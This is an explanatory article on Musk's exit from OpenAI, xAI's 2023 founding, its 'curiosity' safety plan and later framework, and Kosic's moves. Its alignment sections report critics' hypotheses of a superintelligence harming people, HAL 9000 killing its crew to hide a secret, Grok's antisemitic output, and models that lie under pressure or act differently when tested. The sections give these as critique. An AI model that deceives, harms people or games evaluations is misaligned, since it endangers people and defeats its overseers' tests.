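# Former OpenAI figures in the founding of xAI: Elon Musk, Igor Babuschkin and Kyle Kosic

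## Musk's exit from OpenAI in 2018 and the reasons given since

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, co-founded the AI laboratory OpenAI in December 2015. He left its board in February 2018 and announced a competitor, xAI, in July 2023. Two of the eleven people he named as co-founders of xAI, the engineers Igor Babuschkin and Kyle Kosic, had also worked at OpenAI. Of the three, only Musk helped found and govern OpenAI. He and the founders who stayed disagree about why he left, and they have argued about it in court since 2024.

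### OpenAI in 2015 and the price of computing

OpenAI began as a nonprofit with no shareholders. Musk chaired its board with Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Their co-founders included Greg Brockman, from the payments company Stripe, who was chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, a researcher from Google. OpenAI's Delaware certificate of incorporation ruled out private gain and committed the laboratory to open-sourcing its technology "when applicable".

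Musk feared that Google would be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The two sides of the later lawsuit defined AGI slightly differently. OpenAI (2025), in its counterclaims, described AI "with the ability to outperform humans", while Musk's *First Amended Complaint* (2024) described a machine with intelligence for many kinds of task, "like a human". Google had bought DeepMind, then among the most advanced AI companies, in 2014, after Musk tried to stop the sale. Altman used the same worry about Google to recruit Musk. In an email of May 2015, reproduced in *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman*, he wrote that probably nobody could stop AI and that it would be better for someone other than Google to build it first.

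Musk doubted the nonprofit form even before the launch. "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit," he wrote to Altman on 20 November 2015. (A C corp is an ordinary company with shareholders.) He also pressed for a larger public funding figure, and the founders announced $1 billion in commitments, but the nonprofit received much less. OpenAI (2024) reported on 5 March that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts Musk's contribution at $38 million. His lawyers say he supplied most of the money in the first several years, which is compatible with those totals.

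In 2017 the founders sharply raised their estimate of what AGI would cost. The emails that record this come mostly from OpenAI's (2024) second post, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, published on 13 December. On 12 June Sutskever explained to Musk that researchers could now join hundreds of GPUs, the chips on which neural networks train, to run a single experiment a hundred times larger than one machine could handle. Big clusters had previously only let researchers run more experiments at once, which he thought of little use because he attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. A laboratory with few chips could no longer keep pace with Google, and Sutskever reckoned that the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times its former size. OpenAI had the same need for computing power in its main project, a program that played the video game Dota 2, where each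 experiment took more than a thousand processor cores even for the simple one-against-one version of the game.

A month later he asked for 5,000 GPUs instead of 600, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. He guessed that AGI itself would need less than $10 billion of hardware. In November, Brockman estimated that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018, and noted that more money would not speed up the work at that point. But all four founders came to think that OpenAI would later need more than donors would give.

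### The negotiation over control

Musk was open to changing OpenAI's structure. After a meeting on 13 July, Brockman told Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, that Musk thought the nonprofit had been the right structure early on but "may not be the right one now". When the Dota program beat top human players on 11 August, Musk called it "the triggering event" and wrote that evening that it was time for the next step.

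The founders then spent six weeks on the terms of a for-profit company. Musk wanted a majority of the shares. Zilis wrote to Brockman on 4 September that he "sounded fairly non-negotiable on his equity being between 50-60 [per cent]". According to OpenAI, he also wanted to be chief executive and said on one call that he needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. Zilis's message is a record from the time of the demand for shares, but OpenAI published no such record of the remark about Mars.

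Musk set out his plan for the board in an email to Sutskever on 13 September. Holders of common stock would elect three directors, in practice Sutskever, Brockman and Altman. The first round of investors, in which Musk would hold a supermajority, would appoint four. That gave him four of the seven seats, or 57%, and he wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board was to grow to twelve, or more probably sixteen, by adding new lead investors and independents. His four seats would then make up a third of a board of twelve or 25% of a board of sixteen, and he called 25% his "min comfort level".

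How fast his share of the board fell depended on the rule for adding directors. Each new director needed the consent of all but one of the sitting directors, so on a board of seven any two could refuse. The three founders could have kept Musk from packing the board, and Musk's four appointees, if they voted with him, could have kept it from growing at all. Musk's veto was stronger because his appointees would hold a majority as long as the board stayed at seven. Removing a director required the same near-unanimity, so the founders could not have voted out that majority. This is an inference from the terms. Musk did not write that he would block anyone, and he told Sutskever that with good people a board hardly ever came down to a single vote.

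Two days later Jared Birchall, Musk's wealth manager, registered a company for the purpose, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* also recounts. It was a public benefit corporation, a company that has shareholders and a charter binding it to a public purpose. The founders call this a "B-corp" in their notes.

Sutskever and Brockman came close to accepting. On 20 September, they wrote to Musk and Altman under the subject line "Honest Thoughts" that they had made a mistake. They would give up equity and make themselves easy to fire, but they objected that the structure left Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he did not want such control, but they no longer relied on that because he had insisted on being chief executive, a job he said he hated, so that everyone would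 know who was in charge. He had also argued that their freedom to resign would protect them. They disagreed, arguing that a company really on track to AGI would matter more than anyone who left. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They wrote that they shared this fear, so it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

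The two also told Altman they could not see why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motive. They blamed themselves as well for letting the prospect of financial return in two or three years steer their decisions.

Musk replied nine minutes later, according to the timestamps: "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw." He told them they could either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would provide no more funding until they firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was "a fool who is essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". In a second message, he withdrew the terms under discussion. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

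OpenAI chose which emails to publish, so it matters that this one also appears among Musk's court exhibits. A commenter on *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman* compared the two copies and found a one-word difference. A sentence about a "final commitment" and a non-solicit agreement (a promise not to recruit one another's staff) has "given" in one copy and "even" in the other. The difference doesn't affect the dispute over control.

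### Tesla and the departure

*The truth Elon left out* (2026), a post OpenAI wrote against Musk during the lawsuit, gives the fullest account of the following months. According to the post, in early October Zilis passed on what a commitment to the nonprofit would involve: two more board seats for Musk, a promise from Sutskever and Brockman not to quit for some time, and a non-solicit agreement. They considered these terms but never agreed to them. A few weeks later Musk called it a happy accident that the for-profit plan had failed, since it could never have raised enough money, and began to argue for merging OpenAI into Tesla.

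Under the proposal, Tesla's business would pay for the research, giving OpenAI a billion-dollar budget at once and more later. In early February 2018 Musk forwarded an email proposing that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow". He called it exactly right and said Tesla was "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google", though he still thought the chance of counterbalancing Google was small. The other side objected partly on principle. "Honest Thoughts", by Sutskever and Brockman, had already opposed buying the chip maker Cerebras through Tesla, because Tesla owes its shareholders the highest return and OpenAI had a different mission. According to OpenAI, its staff also did not want to work at Tesla. In Brockman's notes of 6 November, which OpenAI later published, Altman suggests telling Musk that they wanted to carry on with OpenAI and that he was welcome to run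 his own effort inside Tesla, though they should revisit this if the two became oddly competitive.

The founders considered raising $10 billion through an initial coin offering, a public sale of newly created digital tokens. According to OpenAI, Musk agreed to the plan in mid-January but dropped it by the end of the month, when the other founders had also turned against it. On 31 January he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google".

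The December 2024 post boils this email down to certain failure unless OpenAI merged into Tesla. What Musk wrote was wider than that. He named two ways out, a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, "perhaps both simultaneously". The first would need far more donations and credible new directors, because the board was "very weak". He was also unhappy with how the others had managed things, and he set out a choice: either they fixed them and he did more, or he would drop to near zero and "publicly reduce my association". He did not want people to credit him with an influence he did not have. Of all the papers from the time, this comes nearest to a statement by Musk of why he might leave, and the summary leaves half of it out. (The email about the cash cow, a few days later, does fit the summary.)

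Brockman answered that evening that the best future would come from a major expansion of OpenAI. He urged that they try their best "to remain a non-profit". In the same email, he reported that investors were very interested and that Altman was working on a new fundraising structure.

On 20 February 2018, Musk said goodbye to OpenAI's staff at a meeting. According to OpenAI, he told them to find their own path to raising billions of dollars a year while he pursued advanced AI at Tesla, the only company he thought could fund it. Five years later, current and former insiders instead recalled him speaking mainly about a conflict of interest.

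### The reasons, in the order they came

The official reason for Musk's departure was a conflict of interest with Tesla. Huddleston (2018), in *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group*, quoted OpenAI's notice that, as Tesla became more focused on AI, his leaving the board would "eliminate a potential future conflict for Elon". OpenAI said he would continue to advise and donate. The conflict already existed. By OpenAI's later account, Musk had asked it in early 2017 to send people to help fix Autopilot, Tesla's driving software, and had then hired one of them, Andrej Karpathy. A conflict with Tesla explains why Musk could not do both jobs, but not why he had given up on OpenAI.

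Musk explained more about his departure on Twitter a year later. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Left OpenAI to Focus on Tesla, SpaceX* (2019) reports that he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's development, had to concentrate on "a painfully large number of engineering & manufacturing problems" at his two companies, and had not been closely involved for more than a year. The last point is consistent with his January 2018 email, in which he admitted that he had had trouble engaging with OpenAI in recent months. He posted the tweets the same week OpenAI demonstrated software that could produce convincing fake news, so he had a reason to stress his distance.

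In March 2023, Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023) made public the story of a struggle for control, drawing on eight unnamed people. They said that in early 2018 Musk told Altman that OpenAI had fallen fatally behind Google and offered to take it over and run it. Altman, Brockman and others refused, and Musk left. According to the sources, few people at OpenAI had believed that he left because of a conflict of interest. Emails published since support the substance of this account but not quite the date. They show that Musk demanded control in September 2017 and that by early 2018 he was proposing a merger with Tesla. The sources were recalling events from five years earlier and may have confused the two proposals, or they may have counted the merger as a takeover, which in effect it would have been.

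Semafor's sources were also unreliable about money. They said Musk had given $100 million, a figure he used himself on Twitter but more than double the later ones, and that he stopped paying after he left. OpenAI says he stopped in the middle of the 2017 talks, when Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and running costs. Musk's email of 20 September, in which he threatened to stop paying, supports the earlier date.

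OpenAI gave its own full account of Musk's exit only after he had sued. According to its March 2024 post, he left because the others would give him neither control nor a merger, and because he thought Google needed a serious competitor and intended to build one inside Tesla. OpenAI also wrote that he put its chance of success at zero when he left. The email containing that figure ("0%. Not 1%") is dated 26 December 2018, ten months after his exit, although his prediction of "certain failure" in January, before he left, meant nearly the same thing.

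Most of these reasons fit together. Musk thought OpenAI would lose to Google without far more money. He wanted control of the company that would raise it, and when he did not get that, he proposed that OpenAI join Tesla. After that failed too, he turned to developing AI at Tesla, which conflicted with his role on OpenAI's board. The 2018 notice mentioned only this conflict.

### Musk's case and the verdict

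Musk's account of who betrayed whom does not fit with the rest. In the *First Amended Complaint*, his lawyers argued that Altman had "feigned altruism" to obtain free start-up capital and a famous name to help him recruit. They wrote that Musk had agreed in June 2015 to give money and help hire scientists on the condition that OpenAI would be a nonprofit that shared its research openly, put safety before profit and worked for the public. The *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), which Musk filed with xAI, included claims of racketeering and breach of charitable trust. In a later filing, which OpenAI quotes in *The truth Elon left out*, his lawyers said that in 2017 Musk had insisted that any new company serve the nonprofit's mission, but his co-founders "secretly had other plans".

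Their best evidence is Brockman's private journal entry for 6 November 2017. Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected Musk to say, "correctly", that they had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit without him. He also wrote that taking the nonprofit from Musk and converting it would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

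OpenAI replied by publishing longer extracts from the journal. It argued that the entry was about whether to accept Musk's October terms, and that Brockman and Sutskever broke no promise because they never accepted them. The longer text supports OpenAI on that point but helps it less on why Musk left, because it also contains the line "the true answer is that we want him out". So at least some of Musk's colleagues would have been glad to see him go three months before he resigned. OpenAI concedes that the others privately considered removing him from the board, but says they did not because they thought it would be wrong. The journal does record Sutskever's feeling that morally they should not push Musk out.

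Musk's lawyers also quoted selectively from the notes of a September 2017 call, citing his wish for an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". In the full sentence, he asks how to "transition from non-profit to something" of that kind that is also "B-corp or C-corp or something", though he adds that the nonprofit should survive in some form. Musk registered a for-profit successor that same month, so he was not then defending the nonprofit against for-profit plans. After 20 September he did defend it, at least for some weeks, and his written complaint from the time about free funding for a start-up supports him.

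The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Musk wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. After three weeks of testimony, both sides told the jury that the case depended on whom they believed. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) quotes Musk's lawyer, Molo, as saying that the defendants could not win if jurors distrusted Altman. Eddy, for the defendants, called Musk a witness "whom no document and no other witness corroborates". That claim is too strong for the autumn of 2017, because Brockman's journal supports some of Musk's account of that period.

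Musk's suit against OpenAI was decided on timing, so no court has ruled on why he left in 2018. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that he had sued too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the limit was three years and that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely.

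Musk called the outcome "a calendar technicality" in a post quoted by The American Bazaar, and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeal may be difficult because the date by which he should have sued is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom reopen those. The judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, according to DW. Swift (2026) reported on 26 May, in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, that Musk's lawyers were preparing both the appeal and a possible second phase in the trial court, on his antitrust claims.

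## The founding of xAI in 2023: who joined and what the mission meant

### From recruitment to launch

Musk began recruiting for a rival to OpenAI early in 2023, five years after his co-founders had refused him control and he had left the board. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November. On 27 February The Information reported that Musk had approached researchers about a laboratory to build an alternative to ChatGPT, and that he wanted Igor Babuschkin, who had recently left Google's DeepMind, to lead it.

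The story ran under the headline "Fighting 'Woke AI'". Its reporters inferred from Musk's complaints about ChatGPT's safeguards that his own chatbot would have fewer restrictions on divisive subjects. Babuschkin told them that Musk's objective was "to improve the reasoning abilities and the factualness of these language models", not to have fewer safeguards, as Prakash (2023) reports in *Elon Musk is working on a rival to the 'woke' A.I. company*.

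The two descriptions overlap. In a December 2022 tweet, Musk warned of the danger of "training AI to be woke – in other words, lie". He regarded political caution in a chatbot as a form of falsehood, so to him reducing restrictions and improving accuracy were nearly the same project. But a model can answer every divisive question bluntly and still get its facts wrong. Babuschkin described an engineering problem, and most of the people who joined in the summer of 2023 were suited to working on it.

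In March 2023, Musk and Jared Birchall, the wealth manager who had registered the abandoned for-profit successor to OpenAI in 2017, incorporated a company called X.AI in Nevada, according to Metz and McBride (2023) in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*. That same month, Musk signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of powerful models for six months. Reid Hoffman, by then a former OpenAI director, told Metz and McBride he looked "a little bit askance" at a man who called for a pause while speeding up his own effort. Hoffman had a competing start-up, but the timing still supports his criticism. Musk answered that July that he would stop advanced AI if he could but did not think it realistic, and that he could only be "a spectator or a participant".

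### The founding team

xAI announced itself on 12 July 2023. Its launch page, xAI (2023), named the team's past employers as DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Research, Microsoft Research, Tesla and the University of Toronto. Two days later the members introduced themselves in a live audio discussion on Twitter Spaces, and Readwise hosts a machine transcript of it. The table combines those introductions with the press's lists, including one by Techopedia.

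| Member | Came from | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Tesla, SpaceX | Co-founder of OpenAI |
| Igor Babuschkin | DeepMind, OpenAI | Game-playing agents, language models |
| Manuel Kroiss | Google, DeepMind | Engineering of large learning agents |
| Yuhuai (Tony) Wu | Google | AI for mathematics |
| Christian Szegedy | Google | AI for mathematics |
| Jimmy Ba | University of Toronto | Co-author of Adam, a standard training method |
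| Toby Pohlen | DeepMind | Imitation and reinforcement learning |
| Ross Nordeen | Tesla, briefly Twitter | Computing clusters and data centres |
| Kyle Kosic | OpenAI | Computing systems for training |
| Greg Yang | Microsoft Research | Theory of very large neural networks |
| Guodong Zhang | DeepMind, University of Toronto | Training of large neural networks |
| Zihang Dai | Google | Design of language models |

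Most of the team came from Google or DeepMind, not OpenAI. Seven of Musk's eleven co-founders had worked at one or both, and an eighth, Ba, listed a DeepMind internship on his CV. Only Babuschkin and Kosic mentioned OpenAI when they introduced themselves. Another co-founder could have interned there without mentioning it, since Ba left his DeepMind internship out of his introduction.

Babuschkin trained as a physicist and worked briefly at the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. He switched fields after seeing results such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. At DeepMind he worked on AlphaStar, which learned the strategy game StarCraft II by playing against itself, and on AlphaCode, which writes computer programs. He was at OpenAI from 2020 to 2022, where by his own account his projects included GPT-3.5, the generation of language model on which OpenAI first built ChatGPT. He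 then returned to DeepMind until Musk approached him. On the call he argued that computing power per researcher had predicted the success of every project he had been on, so xAI should keep its team small and give each member plenty of computing power. Ilya Sutskever had made much the same argument to Musk in 2017.

Kosic started in mathematics and applied physics and ran physics simulations on large computers at a start-up called OnScale. From 2021 to 2023 he worked on high-performance computing (making thousands of chips work on one problem) at OpenAI, specifically for GPT-4. The launch page lists GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 among the systems that team members had worked on or led, but not who worked on each.

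His reason for joining was as much political as technical. "The biggest danger of AI," he said, "is monopolization by a couple of entities." *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'* (McBride and Metz, 2023) also reports the remark. He argued that training a large model takes so much capital that its funders' incentives may not match everyone else's, and that the main remedy is competition. Musk had given nearly the same reason for founding OpenAI to compete with Google. The weakness in this argument is that a new competitor has to raise the same capital and so takes on the same incentives.

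### What "understand the universe" was supposed to mean

The launch page gave the company's goal as "to understand the true nature of the universe" and did not elaborate. Musk tried to explain the goal on 14 July, in a 90-minute session that *Elon Musk says xAI will examine universe, work with Twitter and Tesla* (Dang and Hu, 2023) describes as often meandering. When told that the mission was vague, he answered that understanding the universe is the entire purpose of physics, and he listed open questions: dark energy, the nature of gravity, and why nobody has seen any sign of aliens. He suggested rewording the mission as "what the hell is really going on".

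He also said that nothing should count as AGI until it had solved at least one fundamental question, such as the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

His colleagues described the mission in more practical terms. Szegedy and Wu wanted an AI as good at mathematics as any human, because they thought mathematical reasoning would show real understanding and later help with physics. Another speaker, unlabelled in the transcript, extended the mission to understanding AI itself, arguing that aerospace engineers probably could not build a safe rocket without understanding how it works and that xAI meant to take the same approach to safety. This idea is much more conventional than Musk's own safety claim, and researchers at other laboratories study the insides of their models for the same reason.

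### The curiosity argument

Musk had first made it in public in April. In an interview with the Fox News host Tucker Carlson, broadcast on 17 April, he announced "TruthGPT", a "maximum truth-seeking AI". Such an AI, he said, would be "unlikely to annihilate humans because we are an interesting part of the universe", according to Inquirer's *Elon Musk says he will start 'TruthGPT' AI* (2023). On 14 July he repeated that the safest AI would be maximally curious and truth-seeking, because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". Laid out in steps, the argument is this:

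1. Developers can train an AI to value finding the truth.
2. Such an AI will find humanity more interesting than its absence.
3. It will therefore preserve humanity.

Scott Alexander responded within days on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, with *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He liked the idea but thought it would fail, and that it would be dangerous if it succeeded.

Developers train an AI by rewarding some behaviour and punishing other behaviour. Alexander argued that they can't tell whether this has given the AI a love of truth, because many different goals produce the same behaviour during training. Suppose they reward an AI for acting curious, and it finds lost Mayan cities and sends probes to Neptune's moons. It may have learned to value knowing the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it might then destroy the solar system, because an empty one is easier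 to know completely. Or it may judge how interesting something is by its complexity, in which case it could rank random noise above people. Alexander added that this problem is no worse for xAI than for anyone else.

Musk complained that a model trained to predict the next word will give answers that are "popular but wrong", and that one trained on old enough texts would put the Earth at the centre of the universe. Another member of the team proposed starting with mathematics, where a computer can check proofs automatically, and later extending the method to "fuzzier areas". That would reward correctness instead of agreement with the training data. It doesn't answer Alexander's objection, though, because a system can produce correct proofs without having truth in general as a goal.

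Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, make the same objection in "More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book," part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They cite the antisemitic output that xAI's chatbot, Grok, produced in 2025 after xAI told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well supported. xAI had put that line in Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot before any user writes to it, so the episode is better evidence about instructions than about training. But Musk complained that the problem extended to the underlying model, which supports their objection.

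**Would a superintelligence find people interesting?** Musk compared humanity with the planets, moons and asteroids, and said that even he, a great fan of Mars, found it much less interesting than Earth with people on it. Perhaps so, but a superintelligence could also build other things out of the same matter. Alexander asked whether intelligent lizard-people might start to look more interesting after a thousand years of studying humans. Interest also runs out. Scientists have built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then gone back to less pleasant experiments once they found out. One could answer for Musk that a civilisation, unlike a rat colony, keeps producing new things, but that is a reason to keep it running only if watching it is the best way to learn from it.

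The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a curious AI would leave people alone, because it fails even if the AI is exactly as curious as Musk wanted. Plenty of scientists are curious about fruit flies, Alexander wrote, and "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might scan everyone, dispose of the originals and run simulations, which would take fewer resources. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that happy, healthy, free people are not an efficient means of producing truths. In April, Musk claimed only that the AI would be unlikely to annihilate us. He has also said he wants an age of plenty, but curiosity gives an AI no reason to provide one.

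### The case for not teaching an AI to lie

Musk was tentative about the plan, calling it "the best thing that I can come up with" for AI safety on the evening of the launch, in a Reuters quotation carried by Dezeen. Much of his case was against the alternative of programming morality into the AI. He said this raised the question of whose morality to use, and that a programmed morality can flip into its opposite. The second problem is called the Waluigi effect, after the evil double of Nintendo's Luigi. The idea is that a model that has learned what good behaviour is has also learned how to do the opposite.

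Alexander agreed with the first worry. He found it creepy to build one culture's values into AI and feared it could permanently end moral progress. He saw little evidence for the second, since OpenAI had trained ChatGPT very hard to be anti-Nazi and the result was an anti-Nazi chatbot. If the effect were real, he added, it would also apply to curiosity and produce an AI that preferred moon rocks to people. Musk would presumably reply with what he said on 14 July, that physics cannot be inverted because there is no "not physics". That is true of the facts, but the worry is about the AI's attitude to them.

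Musk's better argument is about honesty and doesn't depend on curiosity. He took it from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the ship's computer, HAL 9000, has orders to take the crew to an alien monolith but also to hide the monolith from them. In Musk's reading, HAL kills the crew so that it can deliver their bodies without their learning about the monolith. He concluded that developers should not give an AI impossible objectives or force it to lie. The mechanism is plausible, though a film isn't evidence for it. A developer who rewards a model for lying also can no longer learn much by asking it questions.

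Musk counted "politically correct" answers as lies, but a chatbot that declines to answer, or reports that people disagree, has not said anything false. Musk himself allowed for reporting disagreement on subjective questions. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that companies train their models to give evasive and sometimes biased answers, but they doubt that this has much bearing on what a superintelligence would later pursue.

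Alexander proposed getting AIs to follow orders first. He argued that Musk could order an obedient AI to be curious, then order it to stop if its curiosity led it to dissect people, but that he could not reverse the decision if he made the AI curious instead of obedient.

### What xAI wrote into its safety policy

On this point xAI's published policy is closer to Alexander's view than to Musk's. From the start, the company had a safety adviser in Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had warned in May 2023 of a risk of human extinction from AI. He took a salary of one dollar to "remain unbiased and not have incentive to limit my criticism", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Launches Another Artificial Intelligence Startup, xAI*. A written policy took much longer. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), dated 20 February, applied only to models not yet in development, and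 the company promised to update it within three months. xAI missed its deadline of 10 May, according to the watchdog The Midas Project, cited in Çelebi (2025), *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*.

The finished version, xAI (2025), came out on 20 August as the *Risk Management Framework*. The mission had become to develop models that "help us all to better understand the universe". To guard against loss of control, xAI proposed to train its models to be honest and to obey a ranking of whose instructions come first, and to tell them in the system prompt not to deceive users. These safeguards reflect Musk's argument about lying, but do not include his idea that a curious AI would spare us.

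xAI tied the release of a model to one number on this risk: a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. A model could thus lie in 49% of such cases and pass. The test is meant to provoke lies, so this isn't a rate for everyday use, but it is a low bar for a company founded on truth-seeking. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected to the choice of test itself, on the ground that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". xAI admitted a related difficulty, that a model which recognises a test may behave differently in it.

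On 30 December xAI (2025) reissued the document to comply with a new California law on frontier AI and kept the MASK threshold. The next version, xAI (2026), took effect on 30 June and states the mission as "to understand the universe through maximally truth-seeking and helpful AI", with rigorous safety at every stage. Its section on loss of control lists human oversight, training against deception and flattery, and trials of AI agents in closed test environments. That section no longer mentions MASK or sets a numerical threshold. Truth-seeking has become an ordinary selling point in the company's product documents. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), for example, describes a "helpful, truth-seeking AI assistant" for tasks such as writing and coding.

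Musk's own thinking also seems to have changed. In August 2026 he told SpaceX employees that Grok would learn from their work, and called them its parents. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026) describes this as a push for human-aligned AI. His approach sounds more like passing on human values by example than relying on curiosity.

### The company's legal form

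Musk set xAI up as a for-profit benefit corporation, similar to what he and the other OpenAI founders had discussed in 2017. Its stated purpose was a "material positive impact on society and the environment", and Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment and a public report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. xAI gave up the status in May 2024, according to state records cited in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own public mission.

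SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026 and kept it as a wholly owned subsidiary, according to NDTV's *The Sale Of xAI Comes With Tax, Financial And Legal Benefits*. it-daily's *xAI Becomes SpaceXAI as Musk Completes the Rebrand* reports that SpaceX retired the brand later that year and that the business now trades as SpaceXAI. Musk announced that he would dissolve xAI as a separate company, though the safety framework of 30 June is in the name of "xAI LLC".

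The sale to SpaceX undid an argument Musk had made on the Spaces call in 2023, that xAI was freer than Google or Microsoft to tell the truth because it had no public shareholders. SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public when it bought xAI. Musk had also suggested on the call that anyone who could prove they were human should have a vote in xAI's future, perhaps for ten dollars.

On 29 April 2026, at the trial of Musk's suit against OpenAI, the company's lawyer William Savitt asked him whether it was a safety risk for an AI company to operate for profit. Musk said it "creates some safety risk" and, when asked whether xAI suffered from that risk, said yes, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He maintained that he had never opposed for-profit AI companies, only the conversion of a nonprofit into one, which he called "having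 your cake and eating it too". That distinction may answer the charge that his lawsuit is hypocritical, but it doesn't reduce the risk he acknowledged at xAI.

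## Kosic's return to OpenAI in 2024 and Babuschkin's exit from xAI in 2025

### Kosic's eleven months at xAI

Kyle Kosic was the first of Musk's eleven co-founders to leave xAI. He joined in May 2023, two months before the public launch, and left in April 2024. By May he was back at OpenAI as a member of its technical staff. The move became public only on 28 June, when Mathews (2024) reported it in *One of the original employees at Elon Musk's xAI has left*, based on Kosic's LinkedIn profile. OpenAI confirmed his return and declined to say more.

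At xAI, Kosic worked on infrastructure, the machines and software used to train the company's models. A slide deck for prospective investors, which Mathews obtained, described him as a full-stack reliability engineer and data scientist. It listed his areas of focus as automation, scalability and distributed computing, which was close to his earlier work at OpenAI. When thousands of chips work on the same job for weeks, some will fail, and a reliability engineer has to make sure that a failure sets the job back by minutes rather than days.

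The deck presented Kosic prominently as a founding member. About a month after he left, xAI announced that it had raised $6 billion at a $24 billion valuation. Mathews does not say whether the investors knew he had left.

Neither Kosic nor xAI answered her questions, and later reports give no reason for the move. Musk was suing OpenAI that spring, though he withdrew the suit in June. Kosic had said on joining xAI that the biggest danger of AI was monopolisation by a couple of entities. His return to OpenAI is a little at odds with that remark, but he may have thought that xAI could now compete without him, or he may just have preferred the job.

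### What Kosic can have done for Colossus

Later reports connect Kosic with Colossus, xAI's computing cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, but they disagree about how much he did. Two of them rely on a Financial Times report about his move to Jeff Bezos's start-up Project Prometheus. The Decoder's *Bezos' Project Prometheus hires xAI co-founder from OpenAI* says he "led the infrastructure behind" Colossus, while Sherwood News' *Bezos poaches xAI cofounder from OpenAI for his Project Prometheus startup* says only that he worked on it. Fortune's *Half of xAI's founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) says he oversaw infrastructure at xAI but doesn't link that work to Colossus.

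By most accounts, Kosic left before construction of Colossus began. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, the company broke ground in May 2024 and built Colossus in 122 days. Musk gave the same figure in a post of 2 September, which Hetzner (2024) quotes in *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus*. He wrote that the team had brought 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips online that weekend, 122 days "from start to finish", which puts the start in the first days of May.

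The Greater Memphis Chamber's *xAI Marks Its Spot in Memphis* implies an earlier start. It dates Colossus's launch to 8 August, "just 122 days after the announcement", which would put the start at 8 April. But the chamber also dates the announcement to 5 June, only 64 days before 8 August, so at least one of these figures is wrong. Even if work did begin on 8 April, Kosic was there for about three weeks of it at most.

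The chips arrived later still. NVIDIA (2024) reported that training started 19 days after the first rack arrived. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk fires up 'the most powerful AI cluster in the world'* (2024) gives the start date as 22 July, so the first rack arrived around 3 July. Data Center Dynamics' *xAI's Memphis Supercluster has gone live* cautioned that it was unclear how much of the cluster was running when training began.

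Kosic therefore cannot have installed or run Colossus as an xAI employee, but he may well have helped to plan it. Surrett recounts in *Behind the Musk deal* that the head of the Memphis chamber pitched the city to Musk by video on 10 March. A company looking for a site needs to know roughly how many chips it will install and how much power they will draw, and whoever oversaw infrastructure would naturally be asked. Kosic could also have written software that xAI used first on its earlier, smaller clusters and later in Memphis. Both possibilities are guesses based on his job and the dates. If "led the infrastructure" means more than this groundwork, it gives him too much credit.

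### What Babuschkin built

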